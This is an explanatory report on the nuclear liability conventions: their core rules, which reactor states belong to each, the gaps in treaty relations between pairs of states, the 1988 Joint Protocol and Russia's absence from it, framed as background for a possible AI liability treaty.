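# Why many states stay outside the nuclear liability conventions, and what that suggests for an AI liability treaty

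## How the nuclear liability conventions work

The nuclear liability conventions are treaties that set out who must compensate the victims of a civil nuclear accident, up to what amount, and in which country's courts. A group of mostly Western European governments signed the first in Paris in 1960, and a worldwide counterpart followed in Vienna in 1963. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed that a reactor could do damage far outside its own country. Governments responded with a protocol linking the two systems and, in 1997, with a stronger Vienna text and another worldwide treaty. Joining is voluntary, and some states with large reactor fleets have joined none of them. Their reasons are now relevant to whether states would join a liability treaty for artificial intelligence.

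Governments wanted special rules for nuclear accidents because they expected ordinary law to fail. According to the official commentary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the damage could be very large and could reach several neighbouring countries, and radiation injuries might not appear for years. If several companies shared the blame, victims would struggle to work out which of them was legally liable. The International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), made a similar case in a 2022 statement published by the IAEA, *Benefits of Joining the Global Nuclear Liability Regime*. INLEX expects general tort law, the ordinary law on suing whoever caused an injury, to lead to long lawsuits in several countries against several defendants,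 with no guarantee that anyone could enforce the judgments or that there would be money to pay them.

The preamble to the Paris Convention expresses a wish to compensate victims fairly without hindering the development of nuclear power. The resulting bargain makes claims easier for victims to win, while letting the industry predict the size and venue of those claims and insure against them.

### The common rules

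The operator, meaning the company or body licensed to run the installation, is liable whether or not it did anything wrong. This strict liability is meant to spare victims from having to prove negligence in a very complex technology. They must still prove that the accident caused their damage, as the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, notes in *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026). Causation can be hard to prove for a cancer that appears decades later. The operator is not liable if the accident results directly from armed conflict, civil war or insurrection. The older Vienna text also exempts the operator if an exceptional natural disaster causes the accident, unless national law provides otherwise. The revised Paris and Vienna texts dropped that exemption.

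Only the operator is liable. Under ordinary law a victim might sue the firm that designed a faulty reactor part, but the conventions bar that claim, and lawyers call the rule legal channeling. Its purpose, on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's account, is to concentrate scarce insurance on one policyholder and to avoid long disputes over who was to blame. The operator cannot pass the bill on to its suppliers either, unless a contract expressly allows it. It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. (The United States reaches a similar result by another route, economic channeling, in which others may be legally liable but the operator's cover pays.)

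In return for carrying all the liability, the operator usually gets a cap on what it owes after one accident. The cap is meant to keep its exposure within what a company can bear and insurers will cover. The current conventions do not require states to set a cap, but they fix a minimum level for any cap a state chooses to set. Germany, Japan and Switzerland leave liability unlimited, according to WNTI. The cap is the most contested of the rules, and even the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, accepts in *Liability for Nuclear Damage* that it socialises the risk. Losses above the cap fall on the state or a pool of operators, or on the victims if neither pays.

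The operator must hold financial security (insurance or another guarantee) so that victims can be compensated even if it goes bankrupt. If the insurance falls short, the installation state (the state where the installation is located) must supply the difference, up to the cap. Insurers must give the authorities at least two months' written notice before cancelling a policy. The Vienna treaties make an exception for a state that runs a reactor itself, which need not insure its own liability.

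The conventions also limit how long victims have to sue. The limits are meant to give operators and insurers a date after which their exposure ends, but they can bar claims for injuries that surface late. The 1963 Vienna Convention gives victims ten years from the accident. The current Paris text and the 1997 Vienna text keep ten years for property and other losses but allow thirty for death and personal injury. Within those periods, national law may set a shorter deadline of at least three years from when victims learn of the damage and who is liable.

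The remaining two rules matter most when damage crosses a border. Exclusive jurisdiction means only one state's courts hear claims, normally those of the state where the accident happened. If it happened outside any member's territory, or nobody can establish where it happened, the installation state's courts hear them. The rule is meant to keep the claims together and stop claimants from choosing whichever court favors them. Equal treatment forbids discrimination by nationality, domicile or residence, so foreign victims share in the compensation on the same terms as local ones.

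The conventions allow some exceptions to equal treatment. The IAEA's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) lets a state depart from the convention's rules for the part of the compensation above SDR 150 million when the victims are in another reactor state that does not offer equivalent benefits in return. An SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about 1.4 US dollars in April 2026. Ten Paris Convention members, including France and Germany, have reserved a similar right to pay less towards damage in states that do not reciprocate.

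### The treaties

Five treaties set out these rules or provide extra money for compensation. The table draws on the treaty texts, including the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) and the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC, 1998). OECD stands for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries.

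| Treaty | Year | Who may join | Minimum operator liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | 1960; current text in force since 2022 | OECD members and associates; other states only if every party agrees | €700 million |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | 1963; current text in force since 2022 | Parties to the Paris Convention | None of its own; public money raises the total to €1.5 billion |
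| 1963 Vienna Convention | 1963 | Members of the United Nations, its specialised agencies or the IAEA | US$5 million at the 1963 gold value |
| 1997 Vienna Convention | 1997 | Any state, by joining the 1997 protocol | SDR 300 million, or SDR 150 million if the state pays the rest |
| CSC | 1997 | Parties to Paris or Vienna, and states whose law follows the CSC's annex | For annex states, the same as the 1997 Vienna Convention |

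SDR 300 million was about 420 million dollars in April 2026. The 1963 Vienna minimum is 5 million dollars, valued at 35 dollars per ounce of gold. That equals roughly 143,000 ounces, so in principle the minimum moves with the gold price. The newer treaties let a state set a much lower liability limit for low-risk installations and for transport if public funds cover the difference up to the normal minimum.

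States that join the CSC from the Paris or Vienna system keep that system's rules. A state in neither system, called an annex state, must bring its national law into line with the rules in the CSC's annex. All members support a shared fund that supplements the first layer of compensation. A state with a nuclear installation must also belong to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety before joining.

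### Treaty relations

Two states have treaty relations when the same liability treaty is in force between them, or when another treaty links the ones they belong to. The 1988 Joint Protocol links Paris and Vienna states, and the CSC links all the states that join it.

Treaty relations exist between pairs of states, so two states may lack them even if each belongs to a liability convention. According to the World Nuclear Association's list for April 2026, Canada belongs only to the CSC, while France belongs to the Paris system and the Joint Protocol but not to the CSC. The two countries therefore have no nuclear liability treaty relations with each other.

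Two states can also be bound to each other only by the weaker of two sets of terms. A state that joins through the IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* is bound by the 1997 rules towards other states that have joined the Protocol. It is bound by the 1963 rules towards states that have accepted only the 1963 text, unless it declares otherwise when it joins.

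The conventions can also cover victims in states that have not joined them. The current Paris text covers victims in a non-member state that has no nuclear installations, on the reasoning that such a state creates no nuclear risk for others. If a non-member state does have installations, the text covers victims there only if that state's law rests on the same principles and offers equivalent benefits in return. The 1997 Vienna text applies to damage wherever people suffer it, and lets a state exclude only those non-members that have installations and do not reciprocate. A victim in a non-member state may therefore well have a claim, but that state has no treaty duties, so its courts need not turn cases away or enforce a judgment from abroad.

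### An accident between states with treaty relations

Suppose a state-owned company runs a reactor in state A. A valve made by a foreign supplier fails, and radioactive material drifts across the border into state B, where a farmer loses a harvest. INLEX's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of joining the conventions, works through cases like this. It predates the CSC's entry into force in 2015. In the first case, A and B both belong to the Paris Convention, or both to the 1997 Vienna Convention.

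The farmer must sue in A, because the accident happened there. If the farmer sues in B instead, the court there must dismiss the case even if the operator does not object. A must have a single court hear all claims from the accident. B's government may sue in A on behalf of residents who consent.

That court applies the convention to most questions, including liability, exemptions and time limits. It uses the law of A for whatever the convention leaves open, such as the form of compensation and how to divide it fairly. It must apply both the convention and that law to the farmer exactly as it would to a farmer in A. If the money is likely to run out, the 1997 Vienna text gives priority to claims for death and injury, so the claim for the lost harvest would come after them.

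Victims can sue only the operator, or its insurer if national law allows a direct claim. A farmer harmed by an accident cannot sue the maker of a valve that failed, but also does not need to find out why it failed.

A state-owned operator might plead state immunity, the principle that shields a state from being sued. The Paris Convention and both Vienna texts remove that defence, except against measures of execution, meaning the seizure of state property to satisfy a judgment. The farmer can therefore win a judgment against A's company but may not be able to seize its assets, and has to rely on A's treaty duty to ensure that valid claims are paid up to the cap.

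The CSC contains no such waiver and leaves the general rules of international law, including immunity, unchanged. It is unclear whether immunity applies between two annex states with no other treaty between them. This probably matters little as long as state A's own courts hear the case, because the annex requires A to make its operators liable and to guarantee payment.

Judgments seldom need to be enforced abroad, because the court, the operator and the insurance money are normally all in A. Enforcement abroad matters when the accident happens during transport through a third member state, because the judgment then comes from a court outside the operator's home country. Other members must enforce it without reopening the merits of the case. Under the Vienna treaties and the CSC, they may refuse only for fraud, for denial of a fair hearing, or because the judgment offends their public policy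 or basic standards of justice. A must also let the compensation leave the country and be converted into the farmer's currency.

### The same accident without treaty relations

Now remove the treaty. Each of these answers comes to depend on national law, and the laws differ.

The farmer may be able to sue in more than one court. Some countries, such as China, require claims to be brought where the accident happened, but a Chinese rule binds only Chinese courts. Others let the victim choose between the defendant's home and the place of the harm. According to INLEX, the European Union's rules of the time allowed a suit either where the defendant acted or where the victim suffered the damage, based on a 1976 ruling by the European Court of Justice. Under rules like these, the farmer could sue at home in B.

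The court then has to decide which country's law governs before it considers the harvest. Most countries apply the law of the place where the accident happened or where it did harm, which may be in different countries. American courts weigh several factors, including where the parties are based and the policies of the states involved, and INLEX thinks the outcome is predictable only in simple cases. The European Union's common rules on choice of law exclude nuclear damage. The farmer is little worse off than under a convention if the governing law imposes strict liability, but if it requires proof of fault, the farmer has to show what went wrong inside a foreign reactor.

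Without channeling, the farmer may sue the operator, the valve maker and anyone else who might be responsible. INLEX observes that victims in this position in practice often have to sue all of them to recover in full. A single court may not have jurisdiction over all the defendants, and the suppliers may have no insurance for this risk.

Immunity becomes an obstacle when the defendant is a foreign state. Customary international law generally protects a state when it acts as a sovereign but not when it acts as a business, so courts have to decide which of these applies to running a power station. After Chernobyl, German courts held that the Soviet Union had no immunity, because a private company could produce and supply electricity in the same way. INLEX cites those rulings but warns that courts elsewhere may decide differently. The 1972 European convention on state immunity does not help,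 because it excludes nuclear damage.

Suppose the farmer overcomes these obstacles and wins in B. The operator's assets are in A, and A's courts decide whether the judgment has any effect there. Some countries enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty, and others only if the foreign country would enforce theirs. A farmer who sued at home to avoid a foreign court may therefore still have to go to court in A. Even if the farmer wins there, exchange controls may delay the payment.

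### One victim or many

INLEX accepts that a single victim may at first sight do better outside the conventions, with a choice of courts, usually including one close to home, and the freedom to sue everyone who may be liable. Victims inside the system often have to litigate abroad, which INLEX describes as a trade-off of channeling. The ban on suing suppliers hurts victims when the operator's money and the public funds run out and a solvent supplier could have paid the rest. INLEX also lists as drawbacks the caps, time limits that are sometimes shorter than those in national law, and the exclusion of military installations. Its partial answer on caps is that, when it wrote the paper, it could name only four countries outside the conventions whose laws provided for more than the revised treaties required: Japan, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States.

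The balance shifts toward a single court when there are many victims and too little money. INLEX compares the situation to an insolvency. If 300 million euros is available for 900 million euros of valid claims, a single court can pay each victim a third of their claim. If separate courts pay claims in full as they come in, the first 300 million euros of claims use up the money and everyone else gets nothing. The quickest claimants are not necessarily the worst injured, and people whose illness appears late would be among the last to claim. One court controlling one fund can also give some claims priority, as the 1997 Vienna rule does for death and injury.

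No state can arrange this alone. A may pass a law that sends every claim to a single court in its capital, but B's judges have no duty to obey it. A treaty between A and B still leaves a gap if the fallout also reaches state C, which has not joined. Victims in C can sue at home, where the cap and the protection of suppliers have no force unless C's own law includes them. Whatever they collect from property in C never reaches the common pool. The amount would depend on what the defendants own there, so a state-owned operator with no foreign property might lose little, while a multinational reactor supplier could lose a lot. INLEX concludes that the conventions can bring the claims together as intended only if many states, and ideally all, belong to them.

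A government can write strict liability, channeling and compulsory insurance into its own law without joining a convention. WNTI lists China, South Korea and South Africa among the countries outside the conventions that have adopted similar principles. But a national law cannot make other states' courts decline jurisdiction, or make those states enforce its judgments or contribute money. INLEX rests much of its case for joining on these commitments from other states. It also concludes that the conventions protect victims considerably better than most national laws do, though one would expect that conclusion from a body that the IAEA has asked to help spread the regime. The argument for one court and one fund holds up without INLEX's authority, but it also implies that a treaty with few members has less to offer the next state that considers joining.

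In its 2022 statement for the IAEA, INLEX urges states with reactors to establish treaty relations with as many other states as practical. It advises states without reactors to consider joining once enough states with reactors have joined that membership would meaningfully benefit their own citizens.

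## Which reactor states belong to which convention

In 2026, 31 states had operating power reactors, and 26 of them belonged to at least one nuclear liability convention. China, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran belonged to none. Many pairs of the 26 members, however, had no liability treaty in common.

A treaty binds a state only once the state has ratified it or taken an equivalent step, such as accession; signing it is not enough. According to the IAEA's treaty records, the UK signed the 1963 Vienna Convention in 1964 and the Joint Protocol in 1988 but has ratified neither. The UK has ratified the CSC but only signed the Joint Protocol, while Ukraine has ratified the Joint Protocol but only signed the CSC. The two countries therefore have no treaty relations on nuclear liability, though either treaty would create them if both had ratified it.

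### The 31 reactor states

The table is in order of fleet size. Most of the reactor numbers come from the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* list for March 2026. The UK figure is from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF, 2026), and the US figure is from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. The reactors total 415. For treaties in force, the table follows the status lists of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and, for the Joint Protocol, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Joint Protocol relating to the application of the Vienna Convention*. The signatures come from the World Nuclear Association's list for April 2026.

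| State | Reactors | Treaties in force | Signed but not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | CSC | |
| China | 58 | None | |
| France | 57 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
| Russia | 36 | Vienna 1963 | |
| South Korea | 26 | None | |
| India | 21 | CSC | |
| Canada | 17 | CSC | |
| Ukraine | 15 | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol | Vienna 1997, CSC |
| Japan | 14 | CSC | |
| United Kingdom | 9 | Paris, Brussels, CSC | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol |
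| Spain | 7 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | Vienna 1963 |
| Czechia | 6 | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol | CSC |
| Pakistan | 6 | None | |
| Sweden | 6 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
| Finland | 5 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
| Slovakia | 5 | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol | |
| Hungary | 4 | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol | Vienna 1997 |
| Switzerland | 4 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
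| United Arab Emirates | 4 | Vienna 1997, Joint Protocol, CSC | |
| Argentina | 3 | Vienna 1963 and 1997, CSC | Joint Protocol |
| Belarus | 2 | Vienna 1963 and 1997 | |
| Belgium | 2 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
| Brazil | 2 | Vienna 1963 | |
| Bulgaria | 2 | Vienna 1963, Joint Protocol | |
| Mexico | 2 | Vienna 1963 | |
| Romania | 2 | Vienna 1963 and 1997, Joint Protocol, CSC | |
| South Africa | 2 | None | |
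| Armenia | 1 | Vienna 1963 | |
| Iran | 1 | None | |
| Netherlands | 1 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |
| Slovenia | 1 | Paris, Brussels, Joint Protocol | |

"Paris" and "Brussels" here mean the current texts. The World Nuclear Association's list doesn't show Belgium under the current Brussels text, but the OECD NEA records that Belgium ratified it. The United Arab Emirates joined the Vienna system through the 1997 protocol alone and is not on the OECD NEA's list of parties to the 1963 convention.

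### Reactors under each regime

The totals below group the same reactors by treaty. The membership numbers come from the OECD NEA's status lists for the Paris and Vienna Conventions, its *Protocol to Amend the 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability* and its *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*.

| Regime | Member states | Members with reactors | Reactors in operation | Share of 415 |
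|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | 16 | 9 | 92 | 22% |
| Vienna Convention, either version | 47 | 13 | 84 | 20% |
| 1997 Vienna Convention alone | 17 | 4 | 11 | 3% |
| CSC | 12 | 8 | 164 | 40% |
| At least one convention | 67 | 26 | 322 | 78% |
| No convention | | 5 | 93 | 22% |

A convention with more members does not necessarily cover more reactors. The Vienna system has almost four times as many members as the CSC but covers about half as many reactors. The stronger 1997 Vienna text has 17 members and applies to 11 reactors.

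The World Nuclear Association also counted about 92 reactors under Paris in April 2026, but only about 78 under Vienna, six fewer than the total here. It gives no breakdown, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The gap is wider for the CSC. An IAEA statement on the UK's accession, republished by the recruitment site Energy Jobline (2025), put the CSC's coverage at about 190 reactors, or around 45% of the world's operational total. The IAEA probably included reactors in suspended operation, which are idle but not permanently closed. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 23 of these in the IAEA's database, in addition to the 415 in operation. They are in India and in Japan, where many units have not restarted since the 2011 Fukushima accident. Both countries are CSC members, so including the idle units brings the CSC total to 187.

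The published figures for the three regimes add up to 360 reactors, which overstates coverage because some reactors fall under two regimes. The UK's nine reactors are under both Paris and the CSC. The United Arab Emirates' four, Argentina's three and Romania's two are under both Vienna and the CSC. The figures in the table add up to 340, and subtracting these 18 duplicates leaves 322.

Ninety-three reactors, or 22% of the world's total, operate in states that belong to no convention. China has 58 of them and South Korea has 26, together nine in ten. By generating capacity, the share is slightly higher, at about 23%.

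Using a later count of China's fleet would still leave 22% of reactors outside the conventions. bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* gives a World Nuclear Association figure of 64 operable Chinese reactors in September 2026. That would put 99 of the 442 reactors that the association counts worldwide outside the conventions.

### Links between pairs of states

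Treaty relations between states matter more to victims across a border than reactor totals do, and the totals do not show which states have them. The eight pairs of states below cover most of the possible situations.

| Pair | Treaty between them | Since |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | Paris and Brussels | 1975 |
| France and Ukraine | Joint Protocol | 2014 |
| France and the United States | None | |
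| United States and the United Kingdom | CSC | 2026 |
| United Kingdom and Romania | CSC | 2026 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1963 Vienna Convention | 2005 |
| Russia and France | None | |
| China and Japan | None | |

France and Germany have the strongest treaty connection of the eight. People in Germany harmed by an accident at a French reactor could claim compensation from both the operator and the Brussels public funds. Germany has closed all its power reactors, so the arrangement now mostly covers harm to Germans from French accidents.

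The tie between France and Ukraine is looser. France is in the Paris system and Ukraine is in the Vienna system, and the Joint Protocol has connected them since it took effect for France in July 2014. The Dutch Treaty Database records that France joined with a reservation. If a Vienna state limits its own operators' liability, France may cap what a French operator owes for damage in that state at the amount that state's law would provide for damage in France. Belgium and Switzerland have made similar reservations. Two states can therefore have treaty relations and still offer each other's victims less than victims in a Paris state would get.

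France and the United States each belong to a liability treaty, and together they have more than a third of the world's reactors. But France is not in the CSC, the only one the United States has joined.

The UK was in the same position toward the United States until the end of 2025. The CSC took effect for the UK on 1 January 2026 (UK government, *Notice of commencement*, 2026), giving it treaty relations with the United States and Romania. Romania had long belonged to both versions of the Vienna Convention, the Joint Protocol and the CSC, but none of these had connected it to the UK, which until then had ratified only the Paris and Brussels conventions.

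Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1963 Vienna Convention, which took effect for Russia in August 2005. Ukraine has signed but not ratified the stronger 1997 text, and IAEA records show no Russian signature or ratification. Only the weak 1963 terms, including the exemption for armed conflict, therefore apply between the two countries.

France has nuclear liability treaty relations with Ukraine but not with Russia, although Russia and Ukraine are in the same Vienna Convention. This is because Russia has never joined the Joint Protocol, which connects only the Paris and Vienna states that have joined it.

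Japan's membership of the CSC gives it treaty relations with seven other reactor states: Argentina, Canada, India, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. It has no treaty relations with the reactor states nearest to it, which are China, South Korea and Russia. In China's case, this is because China has joined no liability convention, according to the IAEA's records.

The 31 reactor states form 465 pairs (31 × 30 ÷ 2). Nine are in the Paris Convention, which gives 36 pairs with treaty relations, and 13 are in the Vienna system, which gives 78. Eight of the Paris states and seven of the Vienna states have joined the Joint Protocol, which adds 56 pairs across the two groups (8 × 7). The CSC adds 25 pairs that no other treaty connects. In total, 195 pairs (42%) have treaty relations, even though 84% of reactor states belong to some convention.

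This total assumes that the United Arab Emirates is bound by the 1963 rules toward Vienna states that are party only to the older text, which is the default. Without those nine pairs, the share would be 40%.

Treaty relations are less common among the states with the largest fleets than among reactor states on average. The United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea have 271 reactors between them, or 65% of the world's total, and no two of them have treaty relations with each other. Romania and the United Arab Emirates, with six reactors between them, each have treaty relations with all 25 of the other reactor states that belong to a convention, while the United States has treaty relations with seven.

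Counting every pair of states equally is crude, because an accident in South Korea could easily affect Japan, while fallout from Mexico is unlikely to reach Armenia. But a treaty can still matter between distant states, since a ship carrying nuclear material may have an accident far from home, and victims may sue a reactor supplier in the supplier's own country.

### How coverage has grown

INLEX, in its older paper on the advantages and disadvantages of joining, estimated that the conventions covered about half of the world's nuclear installations. McRae (2015) gives a more exact figure in *Entry into force of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. On 14 April 2015, the day before the CSC took effect, 193 of the world's 431 commercial reactors (45%) were under a liability convention, 118 under Paris and 75 under Vienna.

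The share of reactors in states that belong to a convention is now 78%, and the whole increase comes from the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC). Paris and Vienna together now apply to 176 reactors, 17 fewer than in 2015. The Vienna total has risen to 84, but the Paris total has fallen to 92 as Germany and other members closed plants. The other 146 covered reactors are in the United States, Japan, India and Canada, which belong to the CSC but to neither of the older systems.

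Most of the increase came in April 2015, when the CSC took effect for the United States and Japan. It took effect for India in May 2016 and for Canada in 2017. Since then, Switzerland has been the only reactor state outside all the conventions to become bound by one. It ratified the Paris Convention in 2009, but according to the OECD NEA the ratification had no effect until the revised text entered into force in 2022.

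By 2021 the CSC covered around 40% of the world's operable reactors, and the Paris Convention covered about 23%. In September 2023, when the CSC had 11 members, the IAEA counted about 180 reactors under it. That number has since risen to about 190, mostly because the UK joined.

That accession gave the UK treaty relations with seven more reactor states, raising its total from eight to 15. Belgium and Spain also gained seven each when the Joint Protocol took effect for them in October 2024 and August 2025. The three decisions created 21 new pairs of reactor states with treaty relations, but they did not raise the number of reactors under at least one convention, because all three countries' reactors were already under Paris. Recent progress has therefore consisted of existing members gaining treaty relations with each other, while the states outside the conventions have not joined.

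New construction is likely to push the share of reactors outside the conventions back up. China had 37 reactors under construction in September 2026, according to bne IntelliNews, and the World Nuclear Association counts 80 worldwide. If builders finish all 80, no existing reactor closes and no state changes its membership, at least 136 of 522 reactors (26%) would be outside the conventions.

Three more countries are building their first power reactors, according to the IAEA's *Country Statistics*. Türkiye belongs to the Paris Convention and Egypt to the 1963 Vienna Convention, and both have joined the Joint Protocol. Bangladesh has joined none of the liability treaties.

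## The 1988 Joint Protocol and Russia's absence from it

When fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders in 1986, nothing linked the Paris and Vienna liability conventions, so people in a state that belonged to one had no assured claim after an accident in a state that belonged to the other. States avoided joining both because two similar but not identical sets of rules would then have applied to a single accident.

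According to the World Nuclear Association, the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency instead worked on a treaty to link the two conventions, which governments adopted in Vienna on 21 September 1988. Under this Joint Protocol, each state keeps its own convention and takes on most of the rights and duties of a member of the other. The protocol would not have helped the victims of Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union belonged to neither convention. Russia has since joined the Vienna Convention but not the protocol.

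No state belonged to both the Vienna and Paris Conventions in 1988, according to the preamble to the Joint Protocol. Slovenia, which had inherited its Vienna membership from Yugoslavia, later had to give it up to move to the Paris Convention. Its Vienna membership ended in November 2002, after it joined the Paris Convention, according to the IAEA's records.

### How the protocol works

Suppose an accident at a reactor in Hungary, a Vienna state, harms people in Germany, a Paris state. Both countries have joined the protocol. Article II makes the Hungarian operator liable to the German victims under the Vienna Convention, as it is to victims in other Vienna states. If the reactor were in a Paris state and the victims in Hungary, the operator would be liable to them under the Paris Convention. The article's text requires only the victims' state to be in the protocol, but a treaty cannot bind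 a state that has not accepted it, so the reactor's state must have joined too.

Article IV applies the first 15 articles of the Vienna Convention and the first 14 of the Paris Convention between the two groups of states, as if all the states belonged to the same convention. Those articles include the rules on legal channeling, exclusive jurisdiction, equal treatment and the duty to enforce judgments. The German victims can therefore claim compensation from the Hungarian operator, but they must do so in Hungary's courts rather than Germany's, and they cannot sue the company that built the reactor.

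The protocol does not extend to the Brussels Supplementary Convention. After an accident in France, people in a Vienna state can claim against the French operator, but the protocol gives them no share of the public money that Brussels states have promised one another.

Article III ensures that only one convention applies to each accident. If the accident happens at a nuclear installation, the convention joined by the state where the installation is located applies. If it happens while nuclear material is in transit, the convention joined by the state where the liable operator has its installation applies.

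Transport had caused particular trouble because, before 1988, two operators could be liable for the same shipment from a Paris state to a Vienna state, under different conventions and with different caps. Both conventions have separate rules for shipments between members and shipments to or from non-members, as the IAEA explains, and both treated these shipments as involving a non-member. Under the Paris Convention, the sender was liable until the material was unloaded in the destination country. Under the Vienna Convention, the receiving operator could be liable from the moment of loading, if it had agreed in writing to the shipment. Shipments between protocol members now follow the rule for members, so liability passes from sender to recipient at a single point, normally one set in their contract.

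Article I defines each convention to include any amendment in force for the state concerned. The protocol therefore needed no revision when governments amended the Vienna text in 1997 and the Paris text in 2004. The drawback is that it can now link a state on the newest Paris terms to a state still on the 1963 Vienna terms, with very different liability amounts on each side.

### Who has joined

The protocol needed ratification by five Paris Convention states and five Vienna Convention states. Sweden was the tenth to ratify, in January 1992, and the protocol entered into force on 27 April. The other Paris states were Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Vienna states were Cameroon, Chile, Egypt, Hungary and Poland. Of the ten, only Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden have operating power reactors today.

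The Dutch Treaty Database now lists 36 parties to the Joint Protocol. The latest is Spain, whose membership took effect in August 2025 and also appears in the Swiss government's notice *Protocole commun du 21 septembre 1988* (2025). The table combines the list with the reactor numbers in the previous section.

| | Paris states | Vienna states |
|---|---|---|
| In the Joint Protocol | 14 | 22 |
| Outside it | 2 | 25 |
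| Reactors in states that have joined | 83 | 38 |
| Reactors in states that have not | 9 | 46 |

The Joint Protocol creates treaty relations between each of the 14 Paris states and each of the 22 Vienna states. Without it, each of these 308 pairs would need its own agreement or another common treaty.

The two Paris Convention states outside the Joint Protocol are Portugal and the United Kingdom. Both signed it on the day it was adopted but never ratified it, and the UK has since joined the CSC, a rival way of linking the Paris and Vienna systems. Argentina and the Philippines also signed without ratifying. Six Vienna Convention states with reactors are outside the protocol, and Russia has 36 of their 46 reactors. The other five are Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Mexico and Armenia.

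Central and eastern European governments were the fastest to join the protocol. Twelve formerly communist states joined between 1990 and 2000, Ukraine last. Several Western signatories took far longer. France took almost 25 years to go from signature to approval, Belgium almost 36 and Spain more than 36. A long absence is therefore weak evidence that a government objects to the protocol, since some governments signed it on the first day and then left it unratified for decades.

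### France's reservation

France approved the protocol on 30 April 2014. At the ceremony, its ambassador, Marion Paradas, described joining as a way to reach a global liability regime (IAEA, 2014). France also attached a reservation to the part of Article IV that gives Vienna states the benefit of the Paris rules.

According to the text published by the IAEA, the Joint Protocol's depositary, France has reserved the right to compensate victims in a Vienna Convention state only up to that state's own liability cap, if it has one. France would have to apply this limit in its own law before any victim received less.

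Ukrainian law caps an operator's liability at SDR 150 million, or about 210 million dollars. A French operator's liability must be at least 700 million euros under the current Paris text. Suppose an accident in France causes 300 million euros of damage in France and another 300 million in Ukraine. The operator's 700 million would cover all of it. If France used its reservation, French victims would still recover in full, but Ukrainian victims would share less than 200 million euros. More than a third of their damage would go uncompensated, even though more than 200 million euros of the operator's liability would remain unused.

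In a worse accident the money would run short, and any compensation Ukrainian victims lost because of the reservation would then go mainly to other claimants, most of them probably French.

The argument for the reservation is reciprocity. After an accident in Ukraine, French victims would have to share SDR 150 million with everyone else the accident harmed, including Ukrainians. Without the reservation, France would be promising Ukrainian victims several times what Ukraine promises French victims. The reservation also gives a Vienna state a reason to raise its cap, because doing so raises the amount its own residents can recover from France. It does not affect states with unlimited liability.

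It may have made joining easier too. Switzerland in 2022 and Belgium in 2024 attached almost identical reservations, so three of the four Paris states that have joined since 2014 have one. Whether any of the three would have stayed out without it is a guess. Spain joined in 2025 with no reservation, and ten Paris states had done so earlier without asking for reciprocity. (Denmark made a reservation, but it only excludes the Faroe Islands.)

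The objection to the reservation is that equal treatment was one of the main things the conventions offered foreign victims. The reservation does not discriminate by nationality, at least on paper. A Ukrainian living in Strasbourg would come under the French limit, and a French visitor harmed in Kyiv would come under the Ukrainian one. But most people harmed in Ukraine would be Ukrainians, and they would lose money because of a cap that their parliament set for a different purpose, to limit what Ukrainian operators owe. The reservation also makes no exception for Vienna states that have no reactors but whose law contains a cap.

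The objection is hard to answer from the victims' point of view, especially after a smaller accident, when nobody else needs the money. Still, Ukrainian victims had no treaty claim at all against a French operator before 2014. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no objections to the reservations from other parties, not even from the Vienna states whose residents could lose out because of them.

### Russia since 2005

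Russia signed the 1963 Vienna Convention in May 1996, but its parliament ratified it only in 2005, as the environmental group Bellona (2005) reported at the time. The Joint Protocol accepts ratifications only from members of the Paris or Vienna conventions, so Russia could not have joined it in the 1990s with its former allies. Russia has been free to join since August 2005, when the Vienna Convention took effect for it, but it has not joined the Joint Protocol, the 1997 Vienna text or the CSC.

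Because Russia had not ratified the protocol, Finland had to negotiate with it separately. The Finnish government noted Russia's absence in its bill, as did the parliamentary committee that examined the bill and the ministry in charge, but none of them reported a reason given by Russia. The explanations at the end of this section are therefore inferences, and much of the evidence for them comes from what Russia was willing to sign with Finland.

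### The 2014 agreement with Finland

Finland belongs to the Paris Convention and the Joint Protocol. It has two Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa, and in 2013 a Finnish company, Fennovoima, ordered another reactor from a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. A cooperation agreement between Finland and Russia had expired in 2004. The two countries had no treaty arrangement on liability for nuclear damage until 2014, according to the bill that put a new cooperation agreement before the Finnish parliament, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle yhteistyöstä ydinenergian rauhanomaisen käytön alalla* (2014).

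After negotiations in Helsinki and Moscow during 2012 and 2013, the Finnish economy minister, Jan Vapaavuori, and the head of Rosatom, Sergey Kiriyenko, signed a general agreement on nuclear cooperation on 25 February 2014. World Nuclear News' *Russia, Finland agree on more cooperation* (2014) described the agreement as a prerequisite for the Fennovoima reactor planned for Hanhikivi. In the Rosatom Newsletter's *By Common Agreement* (2014), Kiriyenko described it as part of a partnership that began with the start of work at Loviisa in 1971.

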